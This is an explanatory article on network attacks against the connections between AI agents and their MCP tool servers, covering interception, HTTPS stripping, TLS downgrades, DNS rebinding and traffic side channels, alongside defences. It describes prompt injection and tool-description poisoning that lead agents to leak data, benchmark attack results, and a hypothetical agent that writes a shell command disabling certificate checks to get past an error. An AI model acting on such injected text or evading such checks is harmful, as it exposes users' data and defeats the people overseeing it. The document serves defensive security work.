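# Network attacks on the connections between AI agents and their tools: interception, downgrade and DNS redirection

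## How a tool call travels from an agent to a server

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Many of those actions are tool calls, in which the agent asks another program, called a tool server, to do something such as search files, query a database or send an email, and then uses the result. Tool servers often run on other people's machines, so the request and the answer cross a network, where an attacker may try to read the messages, change them or redirect the connection. Such attacks are much older than AI agents. In a man-in-the-middle attack, someone between two parties reads or alters their messages without their consent. In a downgrade attack, someone makes the two parties use weaker protection than both support. In DNS redirection, someone makes a server's name lead to the wrong address. Good defences exist against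 all three, but a given agent may not use them.

Most of the discussion below concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024 and that agents use to list and call tools. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) calls it the de facto standard for communication among AI services. Its software kits had reached 400 million downloads a month by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Downloads are a poor measure of live connections because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly. Internet scans are a better guide to the number of servers, and Padilla's *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites scans that had found more than 21,000 publicly reachable MCP endpoints by May 2026.

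### Roles and transports

In MCP, the agent program is called the host. The host creates a client for every server it uses, and each client communicates with exactly one server (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture*, 2026). An agent with a customer database, a calendar and a mail tool therefore has three separate connections, and one can be badly protected while the others are well protected. The client and server exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a convention for writing a function call as text. Each request contains a method name, parameters and an id, which the response repeats.

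MCP has two standard transports for these messages. With the first, stdio, the client launches the server as a subprocess on the same machine. According to Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the client writes requests to the server's standard input and reads responses from its standard output, one message per line. The operating system passes the bytes between the two processes, so no packet leaves the machine, no port is open, and an attacker on the network has nothing to intercept.

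That safety comes from the operating system's pipe. The same message format works over a TCP network connection, but MCP does not encrypt messages sent that way. Stdio also does not protect connections that the server makes to other systems. If a local server fetches the weather from a website, that request has the same risks as any other network connection.

Clients reach remote servers through the second transport, Streamable HTTP. The server provides a single web address, and the client sends each message there as a separate HTTP POST, the kind of request a browser makes when someone submits a form. A Streamable HTTP server can also run on the user's machine, where it listens on a port, unlike a server that communicates through a pipe.

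A local bridge program can make a remote server look local. To the client, *mcp-stdio* looks like a local stdio server, but it relays every request to a remote server over HTTPS, along with the user's credentials. Such bridges exist because many clients supported only stdio; the developers of *MCP Remote* offered theirs as a stopgap until clients added support for remote servers. In the agent's settings, a bridge appears as a command that starts a local program, with a web address among its arguments. The client plays no part in securing the network connection. The bridge holds the access token and must check that it has reached the right server.

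### From the model to the network

Suppose a user asks a sales agent what customer 4417 owes, and the agent can reach the records through a tool server at `https://crm.example.com/mcp`. The client has already sent that server a `tools/list` request. The response gave each tool's name, a description in plain English and a schema for its inputs, and the host added these to the model's context, the text the model works from. The model then uses the user's request and the tool's description to decide whether to call the tool, as Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* explains.

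The model contacts nothing itself. It produces a structured request, which in the format of Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* looks like this:

```json
{"type": "tool_use", "id": "toolu_01", "name": "get_customer",
 "input": {"customer_id": "4417"}}
```

The host passes the tool's name and input to the client for the customer server. If no connection is open, the client needs the server's numeric address to open one. It asks a DNS resolver, usually run by the internet provider, the employer or a public service, to translate `crm.example.com` into that address. The resolver gets the answer from name servers that the domain's owner manages through an account with a DNS company. Plain DNS has neither encryption nor signatures, so the client cannot tell a true answer from a false one.

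Packets for that address then pass from router to router, across networks that belong to different companies. These networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can deliver to, and a false announcement can draw traffic to the wrong network. When the client has connected to a machine, it therefore has no evidence yet that the machine is the right one.

### The TLS handshake

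TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS, is meant to prevent eavesdropping, tampering and message forgery (Rescorla, 2018, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*). According to the current edition of the standard, the Internet Engineering Task Force's *RFC 9846* (2026), this protection should hold even when the attacker has complete control of the network.

In a typical handshake, the client first sends a list of the versions and ciphers it supports, together with its half of a key exchange. The server answers with its choices and the other half. Both sides can then compute the same secret keys, but an eavesdropper who saw both halves cannot. The server also sends its certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a domain name, and signs the handshake with the matching private key. Only the holder of the private key can produce this signature, whereas anyone can copy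 the public certificate for `crm.example.com`, so the certificate alone would prove very little.

The client must also check the certificate. The name in it must match `crm.example.com`, the name the client set out to reach, and the current date must fall between the certificate's start and expiry dates. Its signature must lead back to a certificate authority, an organisation trusted to check control of a domain and sign certificates for it, on a list kept by the client or its operating system. Usually the authority has signed an intermediate certificate, whose key has signed the server's, and the client verifies each signature in the chain. If any check fails, the client should fail closed, which means refusing the connection.

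When every check passes, nobody on the path can read the token or the customer's record. If somebody changes a byte, the receiving side detects it and drops the connection. The checks also confirm which domain the client is connected to, but not whether the people who run it are honest. An observer can still see the server's address and usually its name, as well as the size and timing of the messages.

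These protections work only if the client performs the checks. The TLS standard leaves application designers to decide how to start TLS and how to interpret certificates, and MCP does not specify either. MCP relies on TLS, as the NSA points out, but cannot itself enforce or verify encryption or detect a changed message. In practice, protection depends on whether the address in the settings begins with `https` and whether the underlying HTTP library handles TLS correctly.

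### The message and the answer

Only now does the client send the call. This example follows the form in Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), with an access token added:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: crm.example.com
Authorization: Bearer <access token>
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
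Mcp-Name: get_customer

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_customer",
   "arguments": {"customer_id": "4417"},
   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
       {"name": "sales-agent", "version": "1.0"},
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}}}}
```

The access token is a string that proves permission, and the client normally obtains it through an OAuth login. It is called a "bearer" token because the server accepts it from whoever presents it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* requires the client to include the token in every HTTP request, so an attacker who reads any one request has it. But authorization is optional in MCP, and Padilla found no OAuth on 91.8% of the 414 public servers tested in July 2026, though some of those may use other kinds of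 key. If a server checks no credentials, an attacker doesn't need to intercept traffic, because anyone who can reach the server can call it.

The request also includes its protocol version. Revisions up to and including 2025-11-25 opened with a handshake and could then tie later messages to a session number. Model Context Protocol (2026) shows the same call in the old and new forms. A captured request in the new form is complete without any earlier messages.

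Two of the headers, `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name`, repeat values from the body so that load balancers and gateways can route the call without parsing the body. The server must reject a request if the headers and body don't match. This check catches mistakes and some kinds of trickery, but it doesn't protect against tampering on the path, because an attacker who can rewrite the body can rewrite the headers to match. TLS encrypts the headers along with the body, so a gateway can read them only if it terminates the TLS connection. Because such a gateway can read the headers, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) advises server developers against copying passwords or tokens from a tool's parameters into them.

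The server looks up the customer and replies over the same encrypted connection:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "result": {
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [{"type": "text",
    "text": "Customer 4417: Dana Ruiz, dana@example.com, owes 310.00"}],
  "isError": false}}
```

The client matches the id to its request. The host then adds the text to the model's context as a tool result, and the model either answers the user or calls another tool.

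### Where an attacker can stand

Five positions give an attacker some hold on tool traffic, and each acts at a different point.

| Position | Where it acts in the example | What the attacker can do there |
|---|---|---|
| The local network, such as café Wi-Fi or a compromised office router | From the DNS lookup onwards, on every packet that leaves the agent's machine | Read, block or replace packets |
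| The DNS resolver, or the account that manages the domain | The DNS lookup | Return the address of the attacker's machine |
| The routing system | The route, after a correct DNS answer | Draw traffic for the right address to the wrong network |
| A web page in the user's browser | Outside the remote call; it reaches tool servers on the user's own machine or network | Send its own tool calls |
| A relay, a service the user has chosen to pass traffic through | The HTTP request and the result | Read and change both, including the token |

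TLS protects against much of this. An attacker on the local network, in DNS or in the routing system can send the client to the wrong machine, but that machine has no valid certificate for `crm.example.com`, so a client that checks the certificate will stop before it sends the token. To get the token, the attacker needs a client that skips the check, a connection that never used TLS, or a genuine certificate for the domain. Someone who has taken over the domain's DNS can often get a genuine certificate, because certificate authorities commonly test control of a domain by looking at its DNS records or its website.

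If a developer runs a test copy of the customer server on a laptop over plain HTTP, a hostile web page open in the laptop's browser may be able to call the server without defeating TLS. The page would use DNS rebinding, in which the attacker changes the address a domain name points to after the page has loaded. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore requires servers to check the `Origin` header, which identifies the site behind a browser's request.

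Even when TLS works as designed, the operator of a relay can read the message. The client makes one valid TLS connection to the relay, and the relay makes another to the server, so the message is in plain text on the relay itself.

### Why a changed message does more harm here than on a web page

Someone who tampers with a web page can do real damage, for instance by adding a false login form. But the browser limits what the page's scripts can do, and a person usually reads the text before anything further happens. Dana Ruiz's account manager, for example, might notice that 310.00 had become 31,000.

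An agent may exchange messages with a tool server without a person reading them. Tools in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are designed to be "model-controlled", so the model can find and call them on its own. The MCP specification recommends but does not require that a person be able to refuse a call and that clients validate results before the model sees them.

The messages also affect what the model does next. Tool descriptions do so before any call takes place, because the model treats them as trusted context when it writes the arguments for a call. Padilla identifies this trust as the root of several kinds of vulnerability. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to both a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool descriptions led the agent to expose the user's WhatsApp messages, although the WhatsApp server was sound.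 An attacker who could rewrite a legitimate server's `tools/list` response could influence the agent in much the same way. The client might keep using the forged descriptions after the interception ended, because the response specifies how long the client may keep it.

That demonstration also shows why an attack on one connection can affect others. MCP keeps servers separate, and none of them should see the whole conversation or the contents of another server. But the host combines the tools of all connected servers into one registry for the model and puts their results in the same context. A forged customer record can therefore cause the model to call the mail tool over a connection that nobody has attacked.

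Clients should pass tool errors to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. According to Anthropic, when an error reports a missing parameter, Claude will call the tool again with the missing information filled in. An attacker could therefore forge such an error to obtain details that the original request did not contain.

The simplest attack changes data without adding any instructions. If an attacker replaces the email address in Dana Ruiz's record with their own, the agent may do exactly what the user asked and still send the next invoice to the attacker. A filter for suspicious commands won't detect the change, and neither will a schema check, because the new address is well formed. A confirmation prompt helps little more against changes to the request, because the attacker alters the call after the user approves it, on its way to the server.

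## Interception on the network path

To change Dana Ruiz's email address on its way to the agent, an attacker must first route the packets through a machine they control. This can be fairly easy on a local network, because the protocols a laptop uses to find its router often have no way to check who answers.

### Getting onto the path

Before a laptop can send anything to the internet, it needs the router's hardware address. On most networks it gets this through the Address Resolution Protocol (ARP), by broadcasting a request to every machine on the local network and accepting the reply. Many systems also accept replies to requests they never sent. An attacker on the same network can therefore send the laptop a reply that maps the router's IP address to the attacker's hardware address, and send the router a reply that does the same for the laptop's IP address. Packets in both directions then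 pass through the attacker's machine. If it forwards them, the connection keeps working and the user notices nothing.

The other common method is a rogue access point. The attacker sets up a Wi-Fi network with the same name as the café's, and laptops that have used the real one may join the copy automatically. The attacker's machine then acts as the router and assigns each laptop its DNS resolver. Wi-Fi encryption doesn't protect the traffic from the attacker, because it covers only the radio link between the laptop and the access point.

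Well-run office networks can block much of this interception. Some switches check ARP announcements against a record of which device holds each address, and some Wi-Fi logins require the network to prove its identity with a certificate. But an agent's developer can't control where a user connects a laptop. An agent in a data centre isn't exposed to café Wi-Fi, but a compromised machine on the same network segment can still put an attacker in the path of its traffic.

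Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, illustrate transport tampering with a scenario in which an attacker in a café uses false ARP announcements on the public Wi-Fi to collect a developer's API keys and database credentials. They write that they kept only threats with documented evidence, but this entry reports no actual incident, and the source they cite for it is a general list of API risks from the security nonprofit OWASP.

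### When the traffic becomes readable

An attacker on the network path gains little against a client that uses TLS properly, but if the server's address begins with `http://`, the attacker can read and rewrite every message. Test servers and internal company servers are likely to have such addresses, since their owners may assume that nobody hostile is on the network. Browsers label plain HTTP pages as insecure, but in an agent's settings file the only sign may be that the address begins with `http://` instead of `https://`.

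An `https://` address doesn't help much if the client has its certificate checks switched off. The traffic is still encrypted, so a passive eavesdropper can't read the contents. But an active attacker can answer the client's handshake with a certificate they made themselves and open a second TLS connection to the real server. The client then encrypts every message with keys it shares with the attacker. Some software checks that a recognised authority signed the certificate but not that the name on it matches the server's. In that case the attacker needs only a genuine certificate for a domain of their own, a variant that Shen and colleagues also describe.

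Developers usually switch the checks off for an innocent reason. An internal server has a certificate that no public authority signed, so the connection fails until they disable verification. In Node.js, a common platform for agent software, setting the environment variable `NODE_TLS_REJECT_UNAUTHORIZED=0` disables the checks by default for the whole process, so a line added for one test server can unintentionally expose the connection to `crm.example.com` as well. A browser would show a warning and let a person decide whether to continue, but an unattended agent has nobody to warn, so the developer's choice applies on every network the agent uses.

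Every check can also pass because the machine trusts a certificate authority the attacker controls. Malware with administrator rights can add one to the trusted list, though such malware can often read the tokens from the disk and has little need to intercept traffic. A debugging tool or a company's traffic-inspection product may also have installed an authority for a legitimate reason. Anyone who obtains that authority's private key can impersonate any website to every machine that trusts it.

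### What the attacker gets at each step

Suppose an attacker can read the sales agent's connection to the customer server. The tool list is usually sent first, and from it the attacker learns what the server can do and sometimes what systems lie behind it. Shen and colleagues give the examples of a tool named `delete_user` and a description that contains the name of an internal database. An attacker can also plant false descriptions after the client has first connected. Under Model Context Protocol's current rules, a client can subscribe to notices that the list has changed. On an unprotected connection, the attacker can forge such a notice, wait for the client to request the list again, and reply with a false list.

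An attacker who intercepts the tool call can read its arguments, which for a database tool may be entire queries. If the attacker changes customer number 4417 to another customer's number, or one payee to another, the server receives a well-formed request with a valid token and logs the altered request as coming from the user's agent.

Besides misleading the model, a forged result can now make requests of the client. In the 2026-07-28 revision, a server that needs something before it can finish a call returns a result that requests it, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. The server may request input from the user, text from the client's language model, or the list of folders it may work in. If the client supports these requests, an attacker who controls the results can question the user in the name of a server the user trusts and read the reply.

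Older connections also carry a session identifier. According to the glossary of Zuplo, an API gateway company, in protocol revisions from 2025-03-26 to 2025-11-25 the server issued the identifier in a header and the client repeated it on later requests. Shen and colleagues describe an attacker who sniffs an identifier and uses it to inject events into someone else's session. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the header's removal. A server that needs to keep state between calls now issues a handle and receives it back as an ordinary tool argument.

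This moves the risk but doesn't remove it. If a server treats possession of a handle as permission, an attacker can use a stolen handle just like a stolen session identifier. Shen and colleagues advise tying session identifiers to a particular user. That is sensible for handles too, but an attacker who can read the connection also gets the user's token from the same request.

The token is usually the most valuable thing on the connection, because an attacker who copies it in a café can use it from anywhere until it expires. The NSA objected in May 2026 that the core specification did not require tokens to expire or be rotated. The authorization rules in Model Context Protocol (2026) recommend short-lived access tokens. They require rotation only for refresh tokens, the longer-lived strings that a client exchanges for new access tokens, and only for clients that cannot securely store a secret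 of their own.

### The MCPSecBench experiment

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MCPSECBENCH*, tested interception and 16 other attacks on MCP systems against three hosts: Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI with GPT-4.1, and the code editor Cursor 2.3.29. Each attack had 15 trials. A trial counted as a success if it broke a security condition they had defined beforehand, and as a refusal if the host or the model noticed the attack and declined. The table gives average success rates without added defences.

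| Where the attack acts | Attacks | Claude Desktop | OpenAI | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Prompt injection; tool misuse through a confused model; inconsistent schemas; overlapping slash commands (Cursor only) | 33.3% | 66.7% | 80% |
| Protocol | Interception; DNS rebinding | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Server | Tool shadowing; data exfiltration; look-alike tool names; look-alike server names; indirect prompt injection; tool poisoning; servers that turn malicious after approval | 78.1% | 75.2% | 75.2% |
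| Host | Vulnerable client; configuration drift; sandbox escape; vulnerable server | 58.3% | 75% | 81.7% |

Interception succeeded in every trial on all three hosts, and so did rebinding, in which a web page reaches a server on the user's own machine. The condition that both attacks broke is short:

> For every message *m*: Received(*m*) ⇒ Sent(*m*)

Received(*m*) means that a client or server has received the message. Sent(*m*) means that an authenticated counterpart sent it and that nobody modified it on the way. Taken literally, this integrity condition still holds when an eavesdropper copies a message without changing it, or when an attacker drops a message or delivers an old genuine one again. Yang and colleagues therefore use a wider definition of interception in their appendix, which covers any message that somebody sent and that either leaked or arrived changed.

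TLS with proper checks satisfies the condition for messages from server to client. For messages from client to server, it prevents changes but does not normally identify the client, so the server also needs a token or a client certificate.

Yang and colleagues placed a proxy between the clients and the servers and captured the traffic. They attribute the attack's perfect score to the absence of encryption and authentication, and they don't mention forging a certificate, disabling certificate checks or adding a certificate authority. The server log they print for the rebinding test shows a server at a plain `http://` address. The experiment therefore shows that TLS was missing, not that anyone broke it or that any of the three hosts would have accepted a false certificate.

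Given that set-up, success in all 15 trials is unsurprising. Repeated trials are useful for testing an attack such as prompt injection, which succeeded in 26.7% of the trials on OpenAI, because a model may refuse once and comply the next time. Interception does not depend on the model's judgement, so the result would very likely be the same with the much stronger models of late 2026.

Yang and colleagues interpret the 100% rate as evidence of "a critical gap in the MCP specification itself". This is partly fair, because MCP allows unencrypted connections between client and server and leaves security to implementers. But the test doesn't show how these hosts behave with an `https://` address. A more informative experiment would put the same proxy in front of an HTTPS server, present certificates that are expired, self-signed or issued for the wrong name, and record which hosts refuse to connect.

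They also tried two added defences. MCIP-Guardian has a second model judge the tool calls, and Firewalled Agentic Networks works mainly through fixed rules. Over the 11 attacks that at least one of them could detect, the two stopped 17.9% and 28.9% on average, respectively. The results table marks both as not applicable to interception and rebinding, which doesn't mean they failed. The defences had nothing to act on because a forged record looks like any other.

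For another local-network attack, configuration drift, Yang and colleagues set a local server to listen on every network interface, so anyone on the same network could connect and use its tools. This also worked in every trial. Because the attacker connects as a client and intercepts nothing, encryption alone would not have helped. The server needs to authenticate its callers, or to listen only on the machine's internal address, as the MCP specification recommends for local servers.

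### What correct TLS still gives away

The server's name usually stays visible because the client sends it unencrypted in its first handshake message. One machine may host many sites, so it needs the name to choose which certificate to present. An extension called Encrypted Client Hello hides the name where both sides support it. The names of the servers an agent connects to roughly reveal its tools, and an observer who sees `crm.example.com` followed by a mail server can guess what kind of work the agent is doing.

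The sizes of messages show through as well, since TLS as commonly used adds a roughly constant amount to each piece of data it encrypts:

> size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), two Microsoft researchers, measured how much the sizes and timing of encrypted packets reveal about conversations with chatbots. A chatbot typically streams its answer a few words at a time, so the encrypted traffic shows a long sequence of sizes and pauses. The researchers wrote 100 versions of a question on one sensitive topic, whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models and mixed these queries with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to identify the money-laundering conversations from the sizes and timing alone, and tested them on phrasings the classifiers had not seen.

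McDonald and Bar Or score the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a classifier that makes no mistakes. The best classifier scored above 98% for 12 of the 28 models in their table of results (their text gives 17). The lowest score was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite. They also projected that, if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic, an eavesdropper could find 5 to 20% of the target conversations for 17 models with no false alarms.

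That projection deserves caution, as McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge. Even if a classifier had raised no false alarms on the 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1 in 4,000, at 95% confidence. In traffic with 10,000 innocent conversations for each suspicious one, that rate would produce about a dozen false alarms for every correct hit, even if the classifier caught a fifth of the targets. The leak is real, but the experiment is too small to establish that mass surveillance by this method would be free of errors.

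OpenAI and Microsoft responded to the findings by adding text of random length to streamed answers to obscure the pattern. In a test on GPT-4o-mini, this lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending words in groups of five gave a similar reduction on that model and worked much better on most of the others tested. Injecting dummy packets also gave a similar reduction on GPT-4o-mini, but typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

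These figures all concern chat traffic and don't carry over directly to tool calls. A tool server may return its whole result as a single JSON object, so an observer sees one size and one delay instead of a long sequence. The figures apply more closely to the agent's connection to the company that runs its model, if that connection streams. A series of tool calls to different servers might well form a recognisable pattern, but McDonald and Bar Or did not test that.

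TLS cannot stop an attacker on the network path from cutting the connection. Under the current MCP rules, if the stream closes while a server is sending a response, the server must treat the closure as a cancellation, and the client cannot resume the stream. The attacker can therefore cancel slow tool calls without reading them. If the attacker cuts the connection after the server has sent an invoice but before the agent gets the response, the agent doesn't know whether the invoice went out. If it tries again, the customer may get two. The NSA points out that MCP does not itself ensure that a repeated request takes effect only once, so the tool's developer has to ensure it.

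### What the specification and the official guidance require

The security list in the Streamable HTTP specification covers the `Origin` header, listening only on the local machine, and authentication, but not encryption. Although that list would be the most natural place for an instruction to use HTTPS, the HTTPS rules are in the part on authorization. It requires HTTPS for every address of the authorization server, the system that issues tokens. The addresses to which a login sends the user back must also use HTTPS or be on the user's own machine.

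The same part requires compliance with the communication-security section of the OAuth 2.1 draft, which calls for protection wherever tokens travel, including to the tool server. These rules don't apply to servers that don't use MCP's optional authorization.

The NSA's guidance proposes supplementing TLS with cryptographic signatures inside the JSON message, along with an expiry time and data that lets the receiver recognise a repeated message. The sender signs with a private key, and the receiver checks the signature with the matching public key. This would expose a change made anywhere between the two, including on a relay where TLS ends, but it would not hide the contents. It also works only between parties that have agreed on a format and exchanged keys, so it is realistic within one organisation but difficult for an agent that connects to strangers' servers. The guidance sets no HTTPS-only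 rule and doesn't mention certificate pinning.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose contributors include staff of Anthropic, Google and IBM, has the firmest wording on transport. Its *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) attributes man-in-the-middle attacks on MCP to missing TLS, improper certificate validation or missing mutual authentication. It advises TLS for all data in transit and requires authentication and encryption when a local client uses a cloud server. For HTTP connections, its required controls include mutual TLS, in which the client also presents a certificate. For servers on the user's own machine, it strongly recommends stdio.

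Of the three, the Coalition for Secure AI gives the most usable rule for an ordinary deployment. But the rule is advice, and a client that doesn't follow it can still conform to MCP.

### Making the checks hold

The simplest measure is for the client to refuse any `http://` address outside the user's own machine. Shen and colleagues recommend this for production systems. The client should apply the rule to redirects as well as to its configured address, because an attacker may try to redirect it from HTTPS to HTTP.

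An MCP client should refuse the connection if it can't validate the server's certificate, and it should offer no general switch to turn validation off. This is not enough if the agent can run shell commands, because a model that sees the certificate error may write a command that fetches the same data with verification disabled. The developer has to block that route too. As a simple test, the developer can point the client at three servers, one with an expired certificate, one with a self-signed certificate and one with a certificate for the wrong name, and confirm that it sends no token to any of them.

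Developers will keep disabling certificate checks for internal servers unless they have a practical alternative. A company can run a private certificate authority, use it to sign the certificates of its internal tool servers, and add it to the agent's list of trusted authorities. The client then makes all the usual checks. The company must guard the authority's private key, since anyone who steals it can impersonate servers to every client that trusts the authority. It can limit the damage from a theft by installing the authority only in the agent software that needs it and, where the client enforces such limits, by restricting the authority to the company's own domain names. Node.js, for example, can accept an extra authority for a single process, which takes little more work than turning verification off.

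With certificate pinning, the client stores a fingerprint of the public key it expects from a particular server and refuses any other key, even if a trusted authority has vouched for it. This stops an attacker whose certificate authority is on the machine's trusted list, or who has tricked a public authority into issuing a genuine certificate for the domain. Shen and colleagues recommend pinning for frequently used servers.

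When a server's key changes, every client that pinned the old key refuses to connect until somebody updates its pin. After a key theft, the operator must change the key at once, with no time to warn anyone. Operators can prepare by generating a spare key and having clients pin both in advance. They can also have clients pin the key of a private certificate authority, so that the servers' own keys can change without anyone updating the pins.

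Both arrangements require the people who run the server and the people who run the agent to cooperate. An outside company may change its keys or its hosting provider without telling anybody, and an agent that has pinned the old key will stop working. Shen and colleagues' advice is therefore too broad. Pinning suits an organisation that controls both ends of the connection. For other people's servers, ordinary validation is usually better, because after a few unexplained outages somebody will be tempted to turn the checks off.

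## Downgrades of the encryption

An attacker who can't forge a certificate may still be able to make the client and server use weaker encryption than the strongest they both support, or none. The simplest method is HTTPS stripping, which works on connections that begin in plain HTTP and then move to HTTPS.

### HTTPS stripping

Suppose someone configured the sales agent with the address `http://crm.example.com/mcp`. The server redirects plain HTTP requests to the `https://` address. Two common Python HTTP libraries, requests and httpx, keep the access token when they follow such a redirect, so the agent works and nobody notices that the configured address is missing the "s" in `https`.

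On a café network, the attacker can prevent the move to HTTPS:

1. The client sends its tool call in plain HTTP, and the attacker's machine receives it.
2. The attacker opens an ordinary HTTPS connection to the real server and sends the call there.
3. The server has received a valid HTTPS request, so it sends no redirect and returns the customer's record.
4. The attacker decrypts the record, changes the email address and passes the result to the client in plain HTTP.

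In an SSL stripping attack, the client never starts a TLS handshake, so it has no certificate to check. The server's logs show a normal encrypted connection. The security researcher Moxie Marlinspike demonstrated the attack on browsers in 2009 with a tool called sslstrip.

Plain HTTP requests are riskier for agents than for browsers. A person's first request to a website is often harmless because they haven't typed a password yet. An MCP client that has logged in exposes its token with its first plain HTTP request, even if the redirect to HTTPS then works as intended. MCP also has no mandatory cryptographic identity for servers. As Shen and colleagues point out, trust in a server depends only on its web address or local path, and an `http://` address provides no proof of identity.

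### Why HSTS doesn't protect most agents

Browsers counter stripping with HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS), a standard from 2012. A website sends this header over HTTPS:

```http
Strict-Transport-Security: max-age=31536000; includeSubDomains
```

For the next 31,536,000 seconds, or one year, the browser changes every `http://` address on that domain and its subdomains to `https://` before it sends anything. It also stops letting the user bypass certificate warnings. Browsers ignore the header if it arrives over plain HTTP, because an attacker could have inserted it.

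This leaves the first visit unprotected, so browsers also ship with a preload list of domains they must always reach over HTTPS. Google maintains the list for Chrome, and other browsers build theirs from it. To get a domain on the list, its owner must send the header with a `max-age` of at least a year, include all subdomains and add the word `preload`. Removing a domain takes months, because older copies of the browser keep the list they came with.

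Agent clients usually have neither protection. Requests, httpx and the `fetch` function built into Node.js don't store HSTS headers or consult the preload list. The command-line program curl can store the headers, but only if the user gives it a file for them. Even a library that stored the headers would lose them each time the agent started in a fresh container. New releases could change how these clients behave, so developers should test their own by making an HTTPS request to a site that sends the header, requesting the same site at its `http://` address, and watching whether an unencrypted request leaves the machine.

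Without HSTS, a client can prevent stripping only by refusing `http://` addresses and redirects to them. An attacker can't insert a redirect into a sound TLS connection, but the server may mistakenly redirect the client to an `http://` address. Many servers sit behind a gateway that handles TLS and forwards requests in plain HTTP. If such a server redirects `/mcp` to `/mcp/`, its software may build the new address from the unencrypted request it received and send the client to `http://crm.example.com/mcp/`.

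A redirect with status code 307 or 308 makes the client repeat the whole POST request. If it leads from HTTPS to HTTP, the customer number would cross the network unencrypted. Requests, httpx and `fetch` all drop the `Authorization` header when redirected from HTTPS to HTTP, but they keep an API key sent in a header with another name. Requests and `fetch` follow redirects by default, while httpx does so only if the developer or an agent framework built on it turns this on.

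Server operators can help by answering plain HTTP requests with an error instead of a redirect. An address mistakenly entered with http:// instead of https:// then fails the first time it is used, probably on a safe network. Operators can also revoke any token that arrives unencrypted.

### Forcing an older version of TLS

The client and server agree on a version of TLS during the handshake, and an `https://` address doesn't specify which one. Some old servers dropped the connection when a client offered a version they didn't recognise, so browsers began retrying with weaker versions, if necessary down to SSL 3.0, a predecessor of TLS from 1996. An attacker could trigger the same retries by blocking each handshake until the browser offered only SSL 3.0.

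In October 2014 Bodo Möller, Thai Duong and Krzysztof Kotowicz of Google published an attack, POODLE, that exploited this habit. It depended on how SSL 3.0 encrypted data in blocks. With 16-byte blocks, the receiver recovers each plaintext block *P* from the ciphertext blocks *C* like this, where *D* is decryption and ⊕ combines two values bit by bit:

> *P*ᵢ = *D*(*C*ᵢ) ⊕ *C*ᵢ₋₁

The last block of a message could consist entirely of padding, and the server checked only its final byte, which had to be 15. The attacker replaced this last block, *C*ₙ, with an earlier block *C*ᵢ that ended in one byte of a login cookie. About once in 256 tries, the result happened to end in 15 and the server accepted it. The attacker could then calculate the secret byte:

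> last byte of *P*ᵢ = 15 ⊕ last byte of *C*ₙ₋₁ ⊕ last byte of *C*ᵢ₋₁

Recovering a 40-character secret with POODLE would take roughly 10,000 requests. In a browser, a script on a hostile page could send these requests and adjust their length to move each byte of the cookie into position. An MCP client would give an attacker much less control, and current software doesn't accept SSL 3.0. POODLE is still historically important because it showed that retrying a connection can undo the version negotiation.

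RFC 7507, published in 2015, added a warning signal for clients that still retried failed connections with a lower version of TLS. When retrying, the client adds a special value, `TLS_FALLBACK_SCSV`, to its list of ciphers. If the server supports a higher version than the client is now offering, the retry was unnecessary, and the server refuses the connection with an `inappropriate_fallback` alert. Both sides must support the signal, but a client that never retries with a lower version doesn't need it.

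In *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1*, the Internet Engineering Task Force later deprecated both versions because they lack support for current and recommended algorithms. Python and Node.js now require at least TLS 1.2 by default, and their usual HTTP libraries don't retry with a lower version. However, a developer's own error handling might retry with one, as might an agent that can run shell commands. Separately, MCP clients can fall back to older revisions of MCP itself.

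### How TLS 1.3 detects tampering

Both sides of a TLS 1.3 handshake keep a transcript of every handshake message they send and receive. The server signs a hash of its transcript with the private key that belongs to its certificate. Each side then sends a Finished message, which contains a checksum that only someone with the handshake's secret keys can compute:

> Finished = HMAC(*finished key*, Hash(*handshake messages so far*))

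If an attacker changes even one byte of the client's first message, the client's and server's transcripts of the handshake differ, and the client rejects the server's signature. The Finished message contains an HMAC, a checksum computed with a key, but an attacker who replaced both halves of the key exchange would have the keys to compute it. The signature matters because that attacker could not sign for `crm.example.com`.

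In TLS 1.2, the server's signature covers the random values and its half of the key exchange, but not the list of versions the client offered. An attacker who forced TLS 1.2 and a very weak key exchange might break the keys during the handshake and forge the Finished messages, which normally expose such tampering. In 2015, researchers showed with the Logjam attack that this was practical against deliberately weakened 512-bit keys that some servers still accepted.

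TLS 1.3 therefore adds a marker inside the random value that a TLS 1.2 server signs. Suppose the sales agent's client supports TLS 1.3 and 1.2, the server supports both, and the attacker deletes TLS 1.3 from the client's first message:

```text
Client sends:       versions TLS 1.3, TLS 1.2
Server receives:    versions TLS 1.2
Server chooses:     TLS 1.2
Server's random:    [24 random bytes] 44 4F 57 4E 47 52 44 01
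Client:             aborts with illegal_parameter
```

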